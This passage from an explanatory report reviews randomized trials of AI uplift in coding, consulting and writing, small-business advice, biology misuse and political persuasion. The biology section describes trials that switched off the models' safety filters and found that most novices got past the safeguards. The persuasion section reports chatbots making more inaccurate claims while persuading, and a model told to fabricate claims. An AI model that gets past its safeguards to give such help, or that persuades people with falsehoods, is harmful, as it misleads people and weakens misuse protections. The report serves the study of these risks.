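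That 90% is only a forecast, and the original trial showed that such forecasts are unreliable. But the trial also showed that developers could roughly tell which tasks AI would help with most, which is all METR's argument requires. If developers hold back the tasks on which they expect the biggest savings, and their ranking is about right, the estimate is too low even if every one of their forecasts is too optimistic. How much too low depends on the savings on those tasks, which nobody measured. The 4% for new developers is therefore not a reliable estimate of the typical effect of late-2025 tools, but the data don't support any particular larger number either.

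### Comparing two models instead

METR considered several alternatives. It could randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person worked either always or never with AI. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. It could run shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay, on the theory that people will accept a few days without AI if they are paid enough. It could also go back to giving everybody the same task, as in the early Copilot experiment, or rely more on surveys and records of how developers use agents.

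METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task approach with one large change, which was that nobody worked without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them all to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose, and researchers do it often. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

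This avoids several of the follow-up's problems. Participants can't hold back tasks, because METR chooses them. They don't have to give up AI, so heavy users have less reason to stay away. Counting only active human time also addresses the problem of agents working while their users do something else.

The speed-up is a comparison of progress over time. METR looked at how good a result the Opus 4.6 participants had after eight hours, and then at when the Fable 5 participants reached the same level. They got there after about 4.4 hours:

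speed-up = 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

People with the newer model needed about 45% less of their own time to make the same progress. Unlike the earlier field trials, this design measures what a better model adds. But the estimate comes from a single task that suits AI agents well, because a script's running time gives clear feedback on every attempt. The ratio might be quite different for a research problem where it is unclear what counts as progress.

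The pilot also leaves out the comparison with which METR began. To know how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI, we would need to know how much Opus 4.6 had already helped:

speed with Fable 5 ÷ speed without AI = 1.8 × (speed with Opus 4.6 ÷ speed without AI)

The pilot contains no information about the last ratio. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 made the task take 19% longer, as early-2025 tools did for METR's original developers, Fable 5 makes them only about 1.5 times as fast. The participants' results would look the same in both cases.

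Filling the gap with a number from an older trial would be unreliable. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and multiplying 1.8 by 1.2 gives about 2.2. But those developers were working on their own projects with other tools, and METR doubts the 18% figure. Each new pair of models would add another factor to the calculation, and the uncertainty in every factor would carry through to the result.

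A comparison of two models also misses any effect that they share. If both lead researchers to understand their own code less well, or to spend hours on experiments they would otherwise have skipped, the harm is the same in both groups and doesn't show up in the difference between them. This matters little to a company deciding whether to pay for the newer model, but measuring how much AI speeds up AI research still requires a few researchers who are willing to work without AI.

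## Trials with consultants, writers and other professionals

Most office work can't be checked with automated tests, as code can. To learn whether AI improves a press release or a business plan, researchers usually have to pay other professionals to grade the work without telling them who used AI. Economists and business school researchers began running such trials within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their best-known finding is that AI can greatly improve people's performance on one task and worsen it on another that looks about as hard.

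### Two tasks for 758 consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which employed three of the nine researchers. Every consultant first did a task without AI for a baseline score. The team then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

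The team gave about half of the consultants a job that it expected to suit GPT-4. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected group of customers and develop the idea through 18 smaller tasks, such as describing a prototype, segmenting the market and writing persuasive text. On average, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of these tasks than the control arm and worked 25.1% faster. Graders scored their answers more than 40% higher.

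The other consultants had to tell the head of a fictional clothing company which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with company staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the right answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed the task to work this way. Without AI, about 84% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4 it was about 70%, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting about 60%:

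loss from AI = 84% − (70% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 19 percentage points

The introduction seems to have made things worse, perhaps because it gave people more confidence in the tool. But each arm had only about 125 people, so the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points and could be due to chance. The 19-point gap is too large to explain that way. Graders also rated the written recommendations of consultants with AI more highly, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a client would have had little warning of the mistake.

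Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier". AI does well on tasks inside it and badly on tasks outside it, and where it falls doesn't match people's sense of what is difficult. Both jobs were ordinary consulting work, and nothing in the brand question indicated that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Testing GPT-4 alone would have shown that it failed the brand task, but it took a trial to show that professionals who mostly could have solved the problem themselves would follow the model to a wrong answer.

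The trial does not show how much consulting work lies outside the frontier, because the team built only one outside task and designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. A firm would need to know that share to weigh the 40% gain against the 19-point loss. The two figures also measure different things, since the 40% is a gain in average grade and the 19 points are a drop in the share of correct answers. According to Harvard Business School (2026), the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper.

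### Press releases and delicate emails

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar trial online in January and February 2023, using ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5 model. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email.

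Everyone did the first task before the experiment introduced ChatGPT. Half then signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second task. To give both groups the same nuisance of registering, the experiment had the other half sign up for Overleaf, a text editor that hardly any of them went on to use. Three experienced people from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing how it was written, and most participants earned more for better grades.

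On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. The ChatGPT group's grades were 18% higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because only 80% of the ChatGPT group used it and 10% to 20% of the control group also did.

Participants in Noy and Zhang's trial did little work on ChatGPT's text. A third submitted its first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Their editing didn't raise their grades, and graders scored raw ChatGPT answers as highly as the texts from participants who had used it.

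Noy and Zhang chose tasks that needed no knowledge of a particular company and little factual accuracy, and they expected smaller gains in real jobs. Their follow-up survey two weeks later partly supports this. About a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers. Still, after two months, 42% of the former ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group.

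### Do weaker workers gain more?

Both trials became well known for suggesting that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Among consultants given the shoe task, AI users who scored below average on the baseline improved by 43%, and those who scored above average improved by 17%.

Those percentages compare each consultant's score with their own earlier score, which exaggerates the difference. Some people with a low first score had a bad hour and would have done better next time without any help. This effect can be large. In Noy and Zhang's control group, the correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41, so someone who started one standard deviation below average was, on average, only about 0.4 standard deviations below on the second task, and more than half of the gap closed without AI.

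Noy and Zhang avoid the problem by comparing people who got the same first grade in the two arms. With ChatGPT, the correlation between first and second grades fell to 0.14. People with low first grades gained one to two points out of seven and saved about ten minutes. People with high first grades saved as much time, but their grades did not improve.

The light editing suggests a simple reason. If people hand in the AI's draft more or less as it is, then

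gain in quality = quality of the AI's draft − quality of the worker's own draft

If workers hand in the AI's answer, those whose own drafts would have been worst gain the most, and a worker as good as the AI only saves time. On a task that the AI gets wrong, using its answer makes the work worse, and the people who would have done best alone have the most to lose. On this account, AI narrows the gap between workers without teaching the weaker ones anything. The account applies only to jobs where someone can hand in the AI's answer as the finished product.

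The coding trials are inconclusive because their results for less experienced programmers were mixed. A trial with small businesses in Kenya contradicts the pattern more clearly.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, built an assistant on GPT-4 that business owners could use through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to small Kenyan firms, such as raising money through an informal savings group instead of venture capital.

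The team recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. They ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops, and the median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The team randomly gave 322 the assistant and the other 318 a standard business training guide. The guide was partly meant to make both groups feel they were getting help, since people who know that researchers are hoping for an improvement may report one. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guide. The team surveyed everyone three times before the assignment and four times in the two months after it, and combined the revenue and profit they reported into one index.

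On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Monthly profit after the start was about 25,990 Kenyan shillings with the assistant and 25,700 without it. The working paper's main estimate is a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

Otis and colleagues had preregistered a comparison between owners above and below the median on earlier business results. The final version in the journal *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The working paper had put the loss at 8% and stated the gain more firmly. In their appendix, Otis and colleagues correct the p-values for having tested several effects at once:

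| Effect of the assistant on | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
| All owners | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | 0.09 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.02 |

The loss for the weaker half is therefore better established than the gain for the stronger half. The estimates compare owners with similar owners in the control group, so bad luck before the trial can't explain the difference.

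The weaker and stronger halves asked similar questions, got similar advice and were about equally likely to change something in their business, but they took up different suggestions. Weaker owners with the assistant were especially likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which costs money straight away and may not bring in enough customers. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car wash detergent that customers wanted.

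This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference itself. The groups also reflect revenue and profit, which depend on location and capital as well as judgement. An owner with little cash might choose a price cut because it is the only suggestion they can afford to try.

Even so, the result is more consistent with the writing trial than it first appears. A marketer who pasted in ChatGPT's press release didn't have to judge it, and the graders usually approved of it. A shop owner with nearly two dozen suggestions has to decide which ones to act on, and deciding well is part of what makes an owner strong. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025), which draws on a review of experiments, also lists users' expertise and ability to evaluate output among the conditions for a gain. AI seems to help weaker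 workers most when its answer is good enough to use directly, and stronger workers most when they have to choose among answers of mixed quality. No single trial has tested both situations with the same people.

### Copilot in ordinary office work

In these three trials, the researchers chose what people used AI for. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports an experiment in which workers decided this themselves. It included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, and half of them got Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft's software recorded how long the workers spent on email, meetings and documents, but the researchers couldn't see the content.

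The clearest change was in email, which had taken up 11.7 hours of the average week. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 hours less on it and answered about as many conversations as before. The estimated saving is 3.6 hours, or 31%, for people who became regular users because of the licence, meaning they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. This estimate is probably too high, because it credits the whole saving to regular users, and people who used Copilot in a third of the weeks presumably saved some time too.

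*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* found no change in time spent in meetings, even though workers used Copilot in video meetings more than anywhere else, mainly for summaries. The paper suggests that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The median licensed worker had only one close colleague with a licence. Another possibility is that better meetings attract more work. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at an equal number. The pattern wasn't clearly different for workers with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, so the study could easily have missed a team effect.

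Regular users finished a document about 5% sooner, a much smaller saving than the 40% in the writing trial, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. They finished documents with several authors 25% sooner, in nine days instead of twelve. But Noy and Zhang counted minutes of work, whereas Microsoft counted the hours between a document's creation and its completion, most of which people spend waiting or doing something else.

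Workers with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted their use better than their earlier work habits did. The experiment didn't measure skill or output, so it can't show whether weaker workers gained more. It also can't show what people did with the time they saved, except that regular users had about four more hours a week in stretches of at least half an hour without email.

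### Where the boundary lies in late 2026

All four trials used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer trials with researchers have used better models, but they don't show where AI makes professionals worse. Anthropic's trial with social scientists counted projects and papers, and METR's pilot in November 2026 had no arm without AI.

More recent evidence on the boundary comes from tests of models working alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and struggle to pick out the key findings. Mollick (2026), who also worked on the consultant trial, agrees in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the frontier is still jagged, but no longer because of simple errors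 or hallucinations, which makes the gaps harder to describe. They may also be harder for a user to notice. A consultant in 2023 could have caught GPT-4's mistake by rereading the interview notes, but no such check exists for an accurate report that misses the most important point. Epoch's staff might still do these tasks better with a model than without one.

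## Trials of whether AI helps novices misuse biology

Trials can also measure uplift on work that governments want to keep difficult. One of the main worries about chatbots is that they could help untrained people make a biological weapon. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make one, so they have asked them to write plans, answer hard test questions, or do harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills. On the test questions, novices with AI did far better than novices without it. In the largest laboratory trial, about the same share of participants finished the work with AI as without it.

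### Plans on paper

The first two large public trials appeared in January 2024, and both tested planning. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND, used red teams, groups that play the attacker to expose weaknesses. Each of the twelve cells had three researchers and worked on one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". The cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan.

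Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The overall score was a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 9 on one half and 1 on the other gets a 3 here, rather than the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense because an attack fails if either half fails. Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than cells with only the internet, and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

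Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack. That is a strong conclusion from four cells per arm, especially since they thought that differences between the cells' members probably mattered much more than the chatbot. Walsh (2024) also pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study had only examined the ability to write a plan, whereas RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack.

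OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 100 individual participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half could use only the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

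On a 10-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. The answers also became slightly more complete, although OpenAI notes that this may only be because language models write long answers. None of the gains were statistically significant, and with 100 people the trial could have detected only very large effects.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, from the less restricted model, or from chance.

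### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Much of biology depends on manual skill and judgement that people learn by practice, so someone who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out. Hong and colleagues tested the practical side in a trial with 153 novices, which Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and chatbots. Most of the 153 were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science.

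All participants got four hours of training in using chatbots before the assignment. The control arm could then use search engines, videos, textbooks and old forum posts, but could not ask anyone for help. The AI arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

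The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. Three of them made up the core of reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

| Task | Completed with AI | Completed without AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
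| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Far fewer people finished than experts had forecast, and slightly fewer finished with AI than without it. The p-values come from one-sided tests for a benefit from AI. The p-value of 0.759 means that, if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three quarters of the time.

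Cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, was the task where AI seemed to help most. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. A p-value of 0.059 just misses the usual threshold, but a two-sided test would roughly double it. Hong and colleagues also tested five tasks and didn't adjust for that. If AI did nothing and the tasks were independent, the chance that at least one of the five would look this good could be as high as

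1 − (1 − 0.059)⁵ ≈ 26%

Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture rates were 80% against 63% (p = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who stopped coming, so the intention-to-treat figures in the table are safer to rely on.

### How AI could help without changing the headline

The main result depends on the nine participants who finished all the core tasks, four with AI and five without it. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the order would have reversed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting completion by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

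If AI raised the completion rate by a factor of 1.4, from 6.6% to a little over 9%, on average about seven people would finish with AI and five without it. Counts this small easily vary by two or three people through luck, so in roughly one such trial in five, fewer people would finish with AI than without it. The trial could therefore have produced its main result even if AI gave a modest benefit, which is why Active Site claims only some confidence that there was no large effect.

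Hong and colleagues modelled all five tasks together to get more out of the data. In the main outcome, someone who mastered cell culture but couldn't assemble the DNA counts as a failure, just like someone who achieved nothing. The combined model uses the result of each task and allows for some people being better at all of them. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all.

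The team added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But several versions of the model gave similar combined estimates. When the team split the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm also had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA.

The AI users' lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. Some tasks were also linked, since participants could try to produce the virus only after they had succeeded with the cells. A separate model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI users got further.

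AI seems to have helped people start more than it helped them finish. In the DNA task, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The trial ended after eight weeks, so someone who had got further by then might have finished with more time, or might have been stuck at a step that AI couldn't help with.

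### Test questions on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology-related benchmarks. The tasks involved no laboratory work. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Participants with AI could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

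The paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so:

odds without AI = 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.053

odds with AI = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

accuracy with AI = 0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18%

Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Experts with the internet but no AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

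The study was only partly a randomized trial. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people with science and programming backgrounds to work on the coding tasks with or without AI. The other ten, who had no science background, alternated between the two conditions and supplied the answers for the six question-and-answer benchmarks, so those six results depend on how these ten people used the models. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which few real novices would have.

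AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, a virology design task, where participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Everyone had received the published paper that described the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the paper. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

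Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so progress in AI can't explain why their results differ. Part of the difference is arithmetic. More than half of the novices in the laboratory succeeded at cell culture without AI, so AI could not have made success four times as likely. We can put the results on the same scale by calculating the odds ratio for cell culture:

(53 ÷ 24) ÷ (42 ÷ 34) ≈ 1.8

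On the task where AI seemed to help most, 53 people succeeded and 24 failed with AI, while 42 succeeded and 34 failed without it. Even this result is well below 4.16. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were different. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests and laboratory work.

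Hands-on skill probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. A participant can copy a chatbot's correct answer into a test, but lab work requires turning correct instructions into careful movements and judging by eye whether the cells look healthy. In the laboratory trial, both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Novices may also struggle to notice when a model is wrong about a procedure they have never seen.

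### Models that did better without their users

The models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%, so a novice who copied that model's answers would have roughly doubled their score. The consultants who chose the wrong investment on GPT-4's advice had the opposite problem, since they trusted a model that was worse at the task than they were.

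Elicitation partly explains why novices with AI usually scored lower than the best model alone. Most participants with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. But a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may replace a correct answer with a wrong one after checking. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants found those questions online, which may have helped them.

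Safety filters seem to have done little to stop the participants. About 90% of those with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers inferred this largely from what participants wrote about their work, so some refusals may have gone unmentioned, but frequent refusals would probably have led to more complaints.

The laboratory trial gives less clear evidence of how well participants elicited the models' capabilities. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to check whether something looks right. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI arm became less convinced that chatbots were helping, while the control arm became more convinced that they would have helped. Participants who used the chatbots more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

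That last comparison is weak evidence, because people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps an untrained person, and that their trial may understate what a practised person could do. They also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, so their result is not an estimate of the worst case.

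### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Before Active Site's results appeared, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a similar but much smaller trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days, and each participant could try twice.

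On the first attempt, three people finished with AI and one without it. After two attempts, four had finished with AI and three without it, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group. A difference of one person could easily be luck. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

The team argues for description over hypothesis tests partly because of what it saw while watching these volunteers. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Later, o1 avoided that mistake but gave such long answers that reading them slowed people down. The team would not have found either problem from the success rates alone, and both suggest ways to improve an assistant or to limit its use for harm. The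 team proposes running a few large studies to find where AI helps or fails, then turning those moments into benchmarks for every new model.

But a team can collect this kind of detail and still analyze its results statistically, as the laboratory trial did. The trial's logs show why AI users struggled with the DNA task.

The Los Alamos team also recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, to leave room for AI to make a difference. With such tasks, even a small trial will detect a large effect, such as a third of participants succeeding with AI and none without it. But the Active Site trial had a very difficult main outcome and, at best, a modest effect, which left only nine successes to compare. Recording how far participants get through the steps of a task partly avoids this problem, because it can show differences even when few people finish.

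### Novices or experts

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will learn about the danger late. Past attackers have also included trained scientists. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training in biology, although its attempts at biological weapons failed.

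Novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates would then have about 300 such people, of whom on average 0.2 would have a biology doctorate. An expert's chance of success would have to be about 1,500 times a novice's for the two groups to pose the same risk.

That is less extreme than it sounds, because if a novice has almost no chance of success, 300 novices together still pose less risk than one expert. If AI raises a novice's chance to even a small fraction of an expert's, novices as a group can become the greater risk. The argument for studying experts first is strongest while novices keep failing, and only trials with novices can show when that changes. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to do harm, and nobody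 knows whether they are.

People with some training may matter more than novices or experts. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university biology could gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They expect experts working in their own field to gain mostly speed and help with troubleshooting.

Experts are harder to study, though. They are expensive, and few can spend eight weeks in someone else's laboratory. They also differ from each other much more than novices do, since three years of growing cells and twenty years of running a virology group both count as expertise. A trial would therefore need many of them to get a precise answer.

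Success is also harder to define for experts. A novice who completes a virus has clearly gained something, but an expert might complete it with or without AI. A trial would therefore have to measure time saved or set a harder task, and harder tasks come closer to work that nobody should practise. Each expert could do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. But the tasks must be equally difficult, and what someone learns on the first can carry over to the second, as in any trial that randomizes tasks.

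AI companies have run their own trials with experts on written plans, but there is little laboratory evidence. Chan and colleagues' September 2026 review cites only one randomized laboratory trial of uplift, Active Site's. It also describes experiments in which a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Someone with access to such a robot would need less of the manual skill whose absence seems to have held back the novices of 2025, and a trial in which everyone works by hand can't measure how much less.

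## Persuasion experiments

Trials of persuasion are much faster and larger than trials of laboratory or office work. Learning to grow cells takes weeks, but a political conversation with a chatbot takes about ten minutes, and researchers can measure its effect as soon as it ends. These trials show fairly clearly that chatbots can shift the opinions of people who take part in paid online studies, but they provide much less evidence about what chatbots would do in an election.

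### How the standard design works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns them to a conversation with an AI that argues for the statement, a conversation with a person who does the same, or a control condition such as a chat about something else. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some teams ask for a third rating weeks later.

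persuasive effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40 out of 100, and the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 percentage points, not 12, because ratings rose by 2 points without any persuasion. Persuasion might have moved everyone by 10 points or a tenth of them by 100, so the effect doesn't show that 10% of people changed sides.

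The choice of control affects how a persuasion experiment's results can be interpreted. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares opinion shifts after AI conversations with those in earlier deliberative polls. Its control group chatted with the AI about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned chatbots, and talking to one about anything might change a person's views on those topics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with 30- to 60-second videos of a human advocate. A conversation demands more attention than a short video, so the AI may not be the only cause of a difference between them.

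### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 6.9 points when people read a 200-word message from it, and by about 10.5 points when they talked to it. The team also measured how much several changes to the chatbots added to their persuasiveness. The starting effects below come mostly from the version accepted by *Science*.

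| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of general text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the later one was more persuasive by a larger margin than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. To build the reward model, the team trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent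 the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

The models argued under eight different sets of instructions. Instructions to use facts and evidence were the most effective, while instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

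A fact-checking model, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the chatbots' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the chatbot was told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that has to supply enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

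Falsehoods didn't seem to persuade people better than true claims. Telling one model to make things up didn't increase its persuasive effect, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

### Does it help to know the listener?

An earlier trial had suggested that personalization mattered much more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, education, politics and a few other details. The odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher against a personalized GPT-4 than against an ordinary human (95% interval 26% to 161%). Those odds give the study's most quoted figure:

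1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

Personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent about 64% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human.

The paper originally reported that personalized GPT-4 also beat plain GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error and put the p-value at 0.07. The trial still shows that personalized GPT-4 beat the human participants, but not that the personal details were the reason. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Together with the 0.4-point gain among nearly 77,000 people, these results suggest that basic personal data adds little. None of these trials gave a model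 months of someone's private messages, which might help it more.

### Chatbots against skilled persuaders

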